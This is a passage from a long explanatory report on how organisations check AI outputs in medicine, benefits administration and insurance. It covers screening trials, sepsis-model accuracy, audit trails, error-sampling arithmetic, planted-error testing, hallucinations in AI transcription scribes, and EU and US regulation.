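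Laboratory tests supported the physicians' more cautious view. After the model's advice, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and one of each was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which were negative. For the one patient with a positive malaria result, the model had advised treating only after a positive test, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

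Abaluck and colleagues used another language model to compare each piece of advice with the physician's plan. The tool suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. The health workers therefore did little to separate good advice from bad, even though the researchers had trained them to treat it as potentially flawed.

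If health workers had followed all of the model's advice, they would have made almost three times as many helpful changes, but also three times as many unhelpful ones. Coaching staff to accept more advice, as Penda did, is therefore risky unless the advice is mostly good. When the researchers gave the model the physicians' descriptions of the patients' symptoms and signs instead of the health workers', its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. Better examinations would have solved only part of the problem, which suggests that this tool also needed a better model.

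The Kenyan physicians' much higher rating of the advice is not directly comparable, because they looked only at serious alerts and asked whether the advice was safe and appropriate, an easier standard than matching another doctor's plan. They also hadn't examined the patients, and some of the clinicians who had may have rejected an alert because of something they saw but didn't write down. If so, the 71.6% figure is too harsh on those clinicians.

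Health workers in Nigeria knew that a physician would see every patient after them and that their own plans would not be used. They might have taken more care with the model's advice if they had been responsible for the treatment.

### Breast screening

The evidence on mammography is stronger because researchers can count the cancers that each way of working finds. The largest randomised trial, MASAI, assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's national screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

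*Augmentation or erosion?* reports these results:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. Cancers found between screenings matter because they include those the readers missed. There were slightly fewer of these cancers in the AI-supported programme. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that the programme was not meaningfully worse on this measure.

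Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the benefit to women's health remains uncertain.

MASAI introduced a model and a new division of labour together, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the software's marks and how much from giving only the riskiest images a second reading. The trial does show that a hospital can reduce human checking without losing accuracy if a model is good at choosing which cases need it.

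### One model, seventeen workflows

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study in the Aberdeen area of Scotland. It compared 17 workflows using the same AI tool on mammograms from 10,889 women. All the women had the usual two readers. If neither the readers nor their arbitration process recalled a woman for more tests but the AI would have, radiologists looked again. They reviewed 1,345 such cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

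The other workflows were mostly simulations of what would have happened if the tool had replaced the second reader in some cases. They also used different thresholds for recommending a recall. Four of them show how widely the results varied:

| How the programme uses the tool | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check after two readers (live) | 10.4% more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
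| Replaces the second reader when it and the first reader see no need for recall | No change | 12.2% fewer | 37% fewer |
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | One fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% fewer |
| Replaces the second reader when both see no need for recall, and adds an extra check | 10.4% more | 0.8% fewer | 31% fewer |

The model was the same throughout, so the differences come from the threshold and the division of work between people and the tool. A programme short of radiologists might choose the third option, while one that wants to find more cancers and can recall more women might choose the first.

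The table probably overstates the savings in human readings. It assumes that one person settles each extra check, but in the live part of the study two or three people did. With three people, the last option in the table would save 19% of readings instead of 31%. The simulations also assume that a radiologist who knows the AI is the second reader would read the images as carefully as before. The mammography experiments described earlier give reason to doubt that.

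Improving the model could still have helped. The vendor recommended recalibrating the tool before the study, but the team did not have time to do this and get the necessary approvals. The tool flagged 14.6% of women for recall, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. In more than half of the extra checks that did not lead to a recall, the radiologists dismissed the alert because they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms. A model that made better use of earlier images might have prevented many of these checks.

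The tool also did not read every examination. A software error that logged staff out after 30 minutes kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the tool excluded another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. A programme would have to keep a second reader available for such cases, so its savings would be smaller than the percentages for women whose images the tool read.

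GEMINI helps to explain why the average effect of AI on recalls is a poor guide to its effect in any one programme. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined published studies and found that recall rates were 5% lower with AI (confidence interval from 19% lower to 12% higher). In GEMINI, the effect of a single tool ranged from about 12% fewer recalls to 12% more, depending on its threshold and on who made the final decision. Ciurescu and colleagues also found that the accuracy of AI working alone varied widely between studies, and concluded that programmes should test a tool on their own images before using it.

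Screening is unusually well suited to this kind of comparison because every woman has the same type of image, and biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes. A court that tried 17 ways of using a legal research tool would find it much harder to tell which produced the most correct judgments.

### A model that coaching would not have fixed

Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model meant to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan checked its scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays. Halamka and Cerrato quote the main results in *Learning from AI's Failures*: the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, even though it produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

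The model flagged 6,971 patients, of whom 843, or about one in eight, had sepsis. Many of those 843 were already getting treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

Coaching could not have made this model work well at that threshold. Even if nurses and doctors had responded perfectly to every alert, they would have had no warning for two thirds of the patients with sepsis. A lower threshold would have caught more of these patients but added to the already burdensome number of alerts. The model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. Given one of each chosen at random, it would score the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

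Epic overhauled the model in 2022, STAT News reported. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order may add nothing. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

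These changes are repairs to the model, and the 2021 figures should not be applied to the newer version. A hospital can test its own version in shadow mode, counting only alerts that come before clinicians start treatment, because a later alert can look accurate without helping anyone. If too few alerts come that early, the hospital needs a better model before it spends time teaching staff to respond.

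## What audit trails can and cannot do

Researchers compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what later happened to each patient and found that the model had missed two thirds of cases. If an organisation's software stores only who approved an output and when, the organisation can't make this comparison and has little evidence that the approver checked the output.

### What a record has to hold

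Suppose a benefits office rejects a claim in March on a model's advice, with a caseworker's approval, and the claimant complains in September. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator needs the following:

| What the office keeps | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim as the model received it | A scanning fault may have dropped a page |
| Wage data as they stood in March | Somebody may have corrected them since |
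| The versions of the model and its instructions | Either may have changed since |
| The output and its confidence | A language model may answer differently if the office runs it again |
| What the caseworker's screen displayed | The caseworker may never have seen a warning |
| The time the caseworker spent | Nobody can read a 12-page claim in ten seconds |
| The caseworker's action and reason | The caseworker may have agreed with the output on other grounds |
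| The eventual outcome | A later payslip or appeal may show that the decision was wrong |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) calls this chain, from the source data to the decision's effects, "decision–action lineage".

It is easy to forget to record what the software displayed to the user. An infant died in Nairobi after AI Consult had produced several red alerts, but the software was not reliably displaying them at the time. Someone reviewing only the model's outputs and the clinician's name would probably conclude that the clinician had ignored the warnings.

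A deployer may also be unable to record the model version. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. None of the products gave them a version number, so they could record only the date of each note. A hospital in that position can't tell from its records whether an update caused a rise in errors. But it could run the same set of old recordings through the scribe every month and compare the notes.

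The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommends that AI scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would identify notes that nobody claims to have read, but it would add little more than a name and a time to the record. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) points out that a recorded acceptance does not establish that the accepted work is correct. A rule that somebody must review everything also does not create a record of what the reviewer checked or what they compared it with.

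### Correcting cases, finding faults and assigning responsibility

An organisation can use an audit trail to correct a single decision, find recurring faults in the model or the workflow, or work out who was responsible for an error. To correct a decision, staff need the complete record of that case while there is still time to act. To find recurring faults, they need comparable records of many cases, including cases nobody complained about. To assign responsibility fairly, they need to know what the reviewer saw and how much time the reviewer had.

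Even a log required by law prevents errors only if somebody reads it before the harm occurs or uses it to change the system afterwards. Michigan reviewed its old fraud findings and traced many of the errors to averaged wages, but only years after the agency had accused people.

Tan gives an engineering example in which people used the record in time. An AI tool wrote a program that defined the shape of part of an aircraft wing, and conventional software calculated the stresses. For each of the 17 steps, Tan had specified in advance how to accept the result and what evidence that required. Some stresses were within the limits, but there wasn't enough evidence that a finer calculation would give the same answer, so the workflow sent those results to an engineer instead of passing them. Tan designed and ran this single demonstration, so it can't show how often such records prevent mistakes.

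Penda used its log to change how its staff worked, by telling clinicians how often they left serious alerts unresolved.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose an office picks 300 accepted outputs at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)^300.

If the error rate were about 1%, a sample of 300 outputs would have a 5% chance of containing no errors, so an office that finds none can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n outputs without an error, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 outputs. At ten minutes per output, checking 300 takes 50 hours and checking 3,000 takes 500. A single error in the sample of 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

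A sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the office still has a 22% chance of finding no errors in 300 outputs. An upper bound of 1% also allows up to 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, which may be tolerable if they are typing mistakes but not if they are wrong drugs.

The calculation assumes that the checkers find every error in the sample. If they find only 60%, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%. The sample must also be random and come from one version of the tool.

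Checking a sample corrects very few errors by itself. In the running example, reviewers accept 9,605 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain about six errors, and correcting those would leave 194. The sample is much more useful if the office can find a common cause among the six. For example, if four of them involve handwritten forms, the office could check more handwritten forms and, if the pattern holds, stop using the tool on them.

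### Errors that nobody disputes

Checking disputed cases takes less work, because someone has already pointed to a possible mistake. In the running example, reviewers change 395 outputs, correcting 300 errors and replacing 95 right answers with wrong ones. An audit of those 395 could find all 95 of the new errors, but none of the 200 errors that the reviewers accepted.

The number of overrides can also fall when review gets worse. If tired reviewers correct only 30% of the model's errors instead of 60%, overrides fall from 395 to 245 and accepted errors rise from 200 to 350. A manager who counts only overrides might think the model had improved.

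Appeals also miss errors. Michigan later reversed most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. An office therefore needs to review a random sample of accepted and unappealed decisions, even if it examines every complaint.

### Planting known errors

An office can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in their ordinary work. If they correct 60 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 69%. The office can then estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they have corrected 300 real errors at a catch rate of 60%, the model made about 500, and about 200 remain.

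Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they found it. Airports also use undercover testers. ABC News reported in 2015 that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Ordinary records could not have shown this failure rate, because they don't include weapons that screeners miss.

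The psychologists Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied threat image projection and recommended in 2005 that airports pool many results before they judge an individual screener. The same applies to AI review, where a caseworker who corrects 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%. Hofer and Schwaninger also advised airports to use pictures that represent the items screeners need to find. If an office plants only obvious errors, it will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

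Several of the experiments described earlier planted errors in AI outputs. In *EduPanel*, the experts also disagreed with some of the correct ratings, so an office should include outputs it knows to be right and measure how often reviewers wrongly override them.

Fox and colleagues asked clinicians to check errors that AI models had found in notes, and mixed in some suspected errors that the models had rejected under a strict standard. In one test, an independent clinician judged all 16 items to be real errors, including the four rejected ones. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may all have been real, or that clinicians may tend to accept what they are asked to check. Including some items without errors would have helped to show which explanation was right.

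Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. If a tool is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the office plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see five times as many errors as before. They may become more careful, which is useful while the planting continues, but the measured catch rate will then be higher than the rate when no errors are planted. The software must also remove every planted error before the decision takes effect, whether or not the reviewer found it.

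### Medical transcripts without recordings

Planted errors and random checks both require somebody to know the right answer. For a transcript, that usually means keeping the recording. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) had recordings and human transcripts when they tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. They ran 13,140 short interview clips through it, some from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They looked for clips where runs in April and May 2023 gave different text and Whisper had written more than the person said.

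"Careless Whisper: Speech-to-Text Hallucination Harms" confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%, and judged 38% of the inventions harmful. In one clip, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. The true rate may be higher, because comparing two transcripts of the same clip can miss inventions that appear in both.

Even a low rate of invented text per sentence affects most long transcripts. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* uses a rate of 1.9% for speakers with aphasia and calculates that only about 15% of 100-sentence transcripts would contain no invented text, assuming each sentence carries the same independent risk.

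Whisper invents text much more often when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and others in which the large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of clips without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same version in their own test, and cut this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer speech recognisers wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files, while the paper's own method did so for 4.5%. Repairing the model can clearly help, but some errors remain, and a consultation has plenty of silences in which they could occur, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

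Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that over 30,000 clinicians had begun using Nabla's Whisper-based scribe. The tool erased the original audio for what Nabla's chief technology officer called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth".

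Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations to suppress invented text. Its software also splits each note into single facts, and a language model checks them against the transcript and other information about the patient. This check can catch facts that the note-writing model made up, but it is much less likely to catch those that the speech recogniser made up, because they are already in the transcript. For example, Whisper once invented a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics", and a note that repeated the name would match the transcript.

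The main remaining check is the clinician's memory. Nabla said clinicians review the note soon after the visit, and that it monitors errors through their edits and feedback. It called this a "precise measure of real-world performance" and said nobody had reported invented text as a significant issue. But edits and feedback reveal only the errors clinicians notice, so they can't show how many clinicians miss.

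If a hospital kept the audio and linked it to the text, a doctor could click on a doubtful sentence and hear the few seconds it came from. Auditors could check a random sample of notes and find out whether the speech recogniser or the note-writing model had caused each error. Engineers could test an update on old recordings before installing it, or run each recording twice and look for differences, as Koenecke and colleagues did. The recording could also settle a dispute between doctor and patient about what either had said.

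Nabla lets clinicians opt in to keeping the audio of individual visits, if their employer allows it and the patient consents. The audio helps with a note that already seems likely to cause trouble, but the stored visits are not a random sample. Clinicians may save the difficult ones or avoid saving the sensitive ones, so a hospital could not use the 3/n rule to draw reliable conclusions about the rest.

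### Newer evidence on AI-written notes

Later studies confirm that AI-written notes need checking, though their error rates depend heavily on the method. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians in California rated drafts from their own visits in 2024. Of 356 drafts, 11.5% contained invented information, 18% left something out, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

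Physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited. Some were probably fine, and the published figures don't show how many contained errors. Taylor and colleagues relied on the physicians' judgement instead of recordings, so a physician who had forgotten a patient's remark would not have noticed it was missing. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians also audited their own notes. Omissions are particularly hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong, and all six scribes in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left something out.

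Fox and colleagues had full transcripts of 142 recorded or scripted consultations. They ran the consultations through three AI scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the 565 resulting notes. Other AI calls then tried to refute each suspected error. In 31.3% of the notes, they failed to refute at least one. Two scribes had invented physical examinations for telephone consultations. In another note, a scribe replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps with a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have prevented some invented names and dates. Excluding those errors, 24.8% of the notes had at least one error.

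The number of errors found depended heavily on the standard for counting them. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model the same evidence but more lenient instructions for confirming an error, it confirmed 79% of the suspected errors instead of 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital that tracks errors over time therefore has to keep its checking instructions fixed and record them, or it may think the scribe's accuracy has changed when only the audit has.

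Rates per sentence also sound much lower than rates per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and others in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences contained invented information. If these errors were independent, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

Ontario's government purchasing agency gave the same two simulated consultations to every company that wanted to sell AI scribes to health-care providers. The Auditor General of Ontario found that, of the 20 scribes the agency approved, 9 made up information and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a company's score. Officials replied that doctors must review the notes and that there had been no reports of patient harm involving the roughly 5,000 physicians who use scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking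 Doctor Notes*. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because a doctor who doesn't notice a wrong drug in the notes won't report it.

Patients sometimes catch errors that doctors miss. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes findings on errors in AI-written records from Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports that in one case a scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the tool recorded that the patient had demyelination. Letting patients read their notes adds a check by someone who was at the appointment, although many patients won't recognise a wrong dose or a missing test.

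### What detailed records cost

Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping recordings. Patients tell doctors things they would tell nobody else, and a stolen recording reveals more than a short note. In 2024 an unapproved AI transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Nabla said clinicians overwhelmingly thought that storing recordings of every visit by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Some patients also object to sharing recordings with technology companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Burke and Schellmann she had refused to sign a form allowing this for her child's appointment.

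A hospital doesn't need to keep every recording to estimate how often its notes contain errors. It could ask a random selection of patients for consent, keep those recordings for a month, and delete the others once the doctor has signed the note. If 31% of notes contain an error, a sample of 300 would estimate the rate to within about 5 percentage points. Patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the hospital should record how many refuse. It also couldn't use the deleted recordings to settle later disputes.

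Storing recordings of patient visits is cheap. Fifteen minutes of compressed speech takes up about 4 megabytes, so a million visits would fit on a few large hard drives. Controlling access, handling patients' requests and deleting recordings on time probably cost much more. Keeping records may be easier in other fields. A benefits office, for example, already holds the forms and letters behind its decisions.

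Detailed records also let managers watch their staff. Very short review times can show that reviewers are approving claims without reading them, but time spent is a poor measure of care. An experienced caseworker may need less time than a new one, and a claim can be open while nobody is reading it. If managers set a minimum time, staff will learn to keep claims open that long, whether or not they are reading them.

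People who expect to be blamed may write records to protect themselves. A caseworker who has to justify every override could accept more of the model's answers, or paste the same reason into every case. A doctor might leave a doubt out of the notes because a lawyer could use it later. These habits would make the record less useful for finding faults.

Aviation offers a partial solution. NASA runs a confidential system for American pilots to report mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A hospital could similarly promise to use review times and the results of planted-error tests only to improve the workflow, and to keep individual results from managers. It would still need records that identify the reviewer in cases where a patient is harmed, and it may not be able to keep the test results and review times out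 of court.

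## Who can make the fix and what the law requires

A record of errors is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A benefits office may know from its own files that a tool misreads handwritten forms, but if it bought the tool, it usually can't retrain the model. The developer can, but it sees the forms and the caseworkers' corrections only if the office sends them.

### Who controls what

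| Repair | Who can usually make it | What it requires from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Developer | Examples of errors, with the right answers |
| Recalibrate its confidence | Either | The model's scores, or the outcomes of the deployer's cases |
| Change the threshold | Deployer, if the software allows it | Error rates at each threshold |
| Exclude some tasks | Deployer | The model's known weak spots |
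| Change who checks, and when | Deployer | The kinds of error to expect |

This division has exceptions. Penda could get AI Consult's prompts and alert thresholds changed even though OpenAI had built the underlying model, and Nabla could retrain Whisper because OpenAI had released it openly. A small clinic that subscribes to a ready-made AI scribe can't do either. Those with formal control may also be unable to use it in time, as in Aberdeen, where the vendor recommended recalibrating the mammography tool but the team had no time to get the approvals.

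Even a simple choice of threshold needs knowledge from both the developer and the office using the model. Suppose a fraud detector flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones at a low threshold, or 70% and 2% at a high one. The developer knows these percentages, but only the office knows that it gets 10,000 claims a month, that about 200 are fraudulent, and that its staff can investigate 400. The low threshold would flag 1,160 claims a month and the high one 336, so the office should choose the high one or hire more investigators.

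The developer also has to explain what its accuracy figure means. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that classifies bone marrow cells to help diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. A diagnosis requires at least 10% of the cells to be abnormal plasma cells, but trained specialists disagree about borderline cells. A model trained on one specialist's labels learns that specialist's version of the standard, and a majority vote among several specialists hides their disagreement. An accuracy of 94% therefore means that the model agrees with those labels 94% of the time. A hospital whose specialists classify borderline cells differently will see more apparent errors, and it can't tell whether to retrain the model or its staff until it knows who labelled the data.

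In return, the deployer should tell the developer how staff use the outputs, when an input such as a blood test changes, and which outputs turned out to be wrong. It should report errors found through random checks as well as through complaints. Both sides have reasons to withhold information. A hospital has to protect patients' privacy and may fear that an error report will be used against it in court, while a developer may not want to publish its product's weaknesses.

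### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this exchange compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include tools that help decide who gets public benefits, tools that help judges research the law, and many AI medical devices. Legal research tools for lawyers are generally not classed as high-risk. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

None of the duties in the table below applies yet. The EU postponed them in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Machinery will get matching requirements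 under its own regulation, also by 2 August 2028.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | The system can log events automatically |
| 13 | Developer | Instructions state accuracy, limits, planned changes and oversight measures |
| 14 | Developer | People can understand, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias |
| 15 | Developer | Accuracy and robustness are "appropriate" |
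| 26 | Deployer | Staff follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the system, and keep its logs |

In the European Commission's online text of the Act, *Article 15* requires the developer to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions, but sets no minimum. *Article 13* requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could lower the accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well the system works for particular groups. Neither article mentions calibration, although a developer could report it as one of its accuracy measures.

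The logging rules require much less than an investigator would need. *Article 12* requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but only logs from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, must record who verified a result. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. A benefits office that rejected a claim in March and kept the logs for only six months might have deleted them before the claimant complained in late September.

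Under *Article 14*, the developer must supply a system that lets overseers understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias. The developer can build the safeguards into the software or specify measures for the deployer to take. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

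*Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell the developer about serious incidents, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates certain serious risks. It must tell people affected by decisions under Annex III that it is using the system. But the deployer may still organise its own staff, and the article sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

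Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The developer has to make overseers aware of the bias, but its causes include the work setting, which the deployer controls. For example, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but only the deployer can give a caseworker ten minutes per claim. Awareness alone may not help much, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

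The 2026 amendments also relaxed a general duty to train staff, which has applied since February 2025 and is not limited to high-risk systems. Developers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Another amendment should help deployers find errors by extending to them a limited permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A benefits office could use such data to check whether a tool makes more errors for one ethnic group.

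### How the Act can discourage model repair

A deployer that repairs a model may take on the developer's duties. Under *Article 25*, this happens when a deployer makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system or puts its own name on it. Roughly, a modification is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system complies with the Act or changes the system's purpose. Changing a threshold within the range given in the instructions should not count, but retraining a sepsis model on a hospital's own patients might, unless the developer had planned for it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this in June. Until it is clear which modifications are substantial, a cautious hospital has a legal reason to change its workflow even when the fault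 is in the model.

Developers of older products face a similar incentive. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A developer could therefore avoid the rules by leaving an old model unchanged, even if it needs a redesign. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital could keep using an unchanged older tool after that date.

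### Planned changes and decision support in the United States

The FDA has a procedure that makes it easier to repair a medical device's model after approval. Normally, a developer needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the developer can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe each planned change, include a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its risks. For example, a developer could plan to retrain a mammography tool on images from a new scanner and release the update only if the tool still found as many cancers in a fixed set of tests. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make that change without another application, but it can't use the plan to change the tool's purpose.

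A planned update can still disrupt the workflow by moving errors to cases that staff no longer check, and a test of overall accuracy won't detect this. The FDA regulates devices but generally not how doctors practise, so a hospital has to find out for itself whether the errors have moved.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain software tools that support clinicians' decisions from device regulation, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one from 6 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the resulting division between exempt "non-device" software and "device" software, which the FDA regulates.

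To be exempt, a tool must meet four criteria. It can't analyse medical images, which rules out mammography software. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends stating the tool's purpose, intended patients and required inputs, and how the developer built and validated it. A tool like AI Consult, which comments on written notes, might qualify if clinicians could check the basis for its comments.

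The new guidance treats urgency as an obstacle to independent review. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider both how quickly the clinician has to decide and how automated the software is. Considering urgency makes sense, because a nurse with two minutes to respond to a sepsis alert can't read how the model was validated. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained which decisions count as time-critical, so developers have to guess.

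The FDA also changed its position on single recommendations. Previously, software had to offer a list of treatments to be exempt. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency now won't enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. The older preference for lists was based on the assumption that several options would make clinicians think. Spitzer and colleagues' small experiment with ranked lists of diagnoses gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

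The fourth criterion is about what a tool is designed to allow, so a developer doesn't have to show that clinicians catch its errors. Seeing the basis for a tool's advice can make errors harder to catch. In the citation experiment described earlier, physicians resisted wrong advice much less often when they thought a source supported it.

### Human review of insurance denials

American health insurers use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and some states now require a person to make the final decision to deny it. Arizona's HB 2175, signed in May 2025 and in effect since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, which would include software.

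Requiring review only for denials is sensible because an insurer already has a financial reason to catch wrong approvals, whereas the patient bears the harm of a wrong denial. But "solely" is a weak limit, since a director who opens the file, glances at one test result and accepts the software's recommendation could argue that they didn't rely on it alone. The director also works for the insurer, which saves money when a denial stands.

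An older case shows how quick a required review can be. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program compared diagnoses with a list of approved tests and procedures, and doctors rejected the mismatched claims in batches. State laws generally already required a doctor's review before such denials. Although patients could still be left with the bill, Cigna replied that the program did not deny anyone care, because the patients had already been treated, and that it sped up payment of routine claims.

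A reviewer also needs permission to disagree. In 2023 STAT reported that managers at a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, another large insurer, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool only guided decisions about care. A law requiring staff to sign each decision would not have made their judgement independent if they could lose their jobs for departing from the prediction.

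### Review that satisfies the law

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, told the IAPP that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" (IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*). The rules above could encourage this view, because none of them explicitly requires an organisation to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch.

Suppose the reviewers in the running example become so overloaded that they correct only 10% of the model's errors but still change 1% of its correct outputs to wrong ones. They leave 450 errors and add 95, for a total of 545, compared with 500 without review. The office could still show a regulator complete logs and trained overseers with the power to override the tool, and even an honest manager might not know that the review was adding errors overall.

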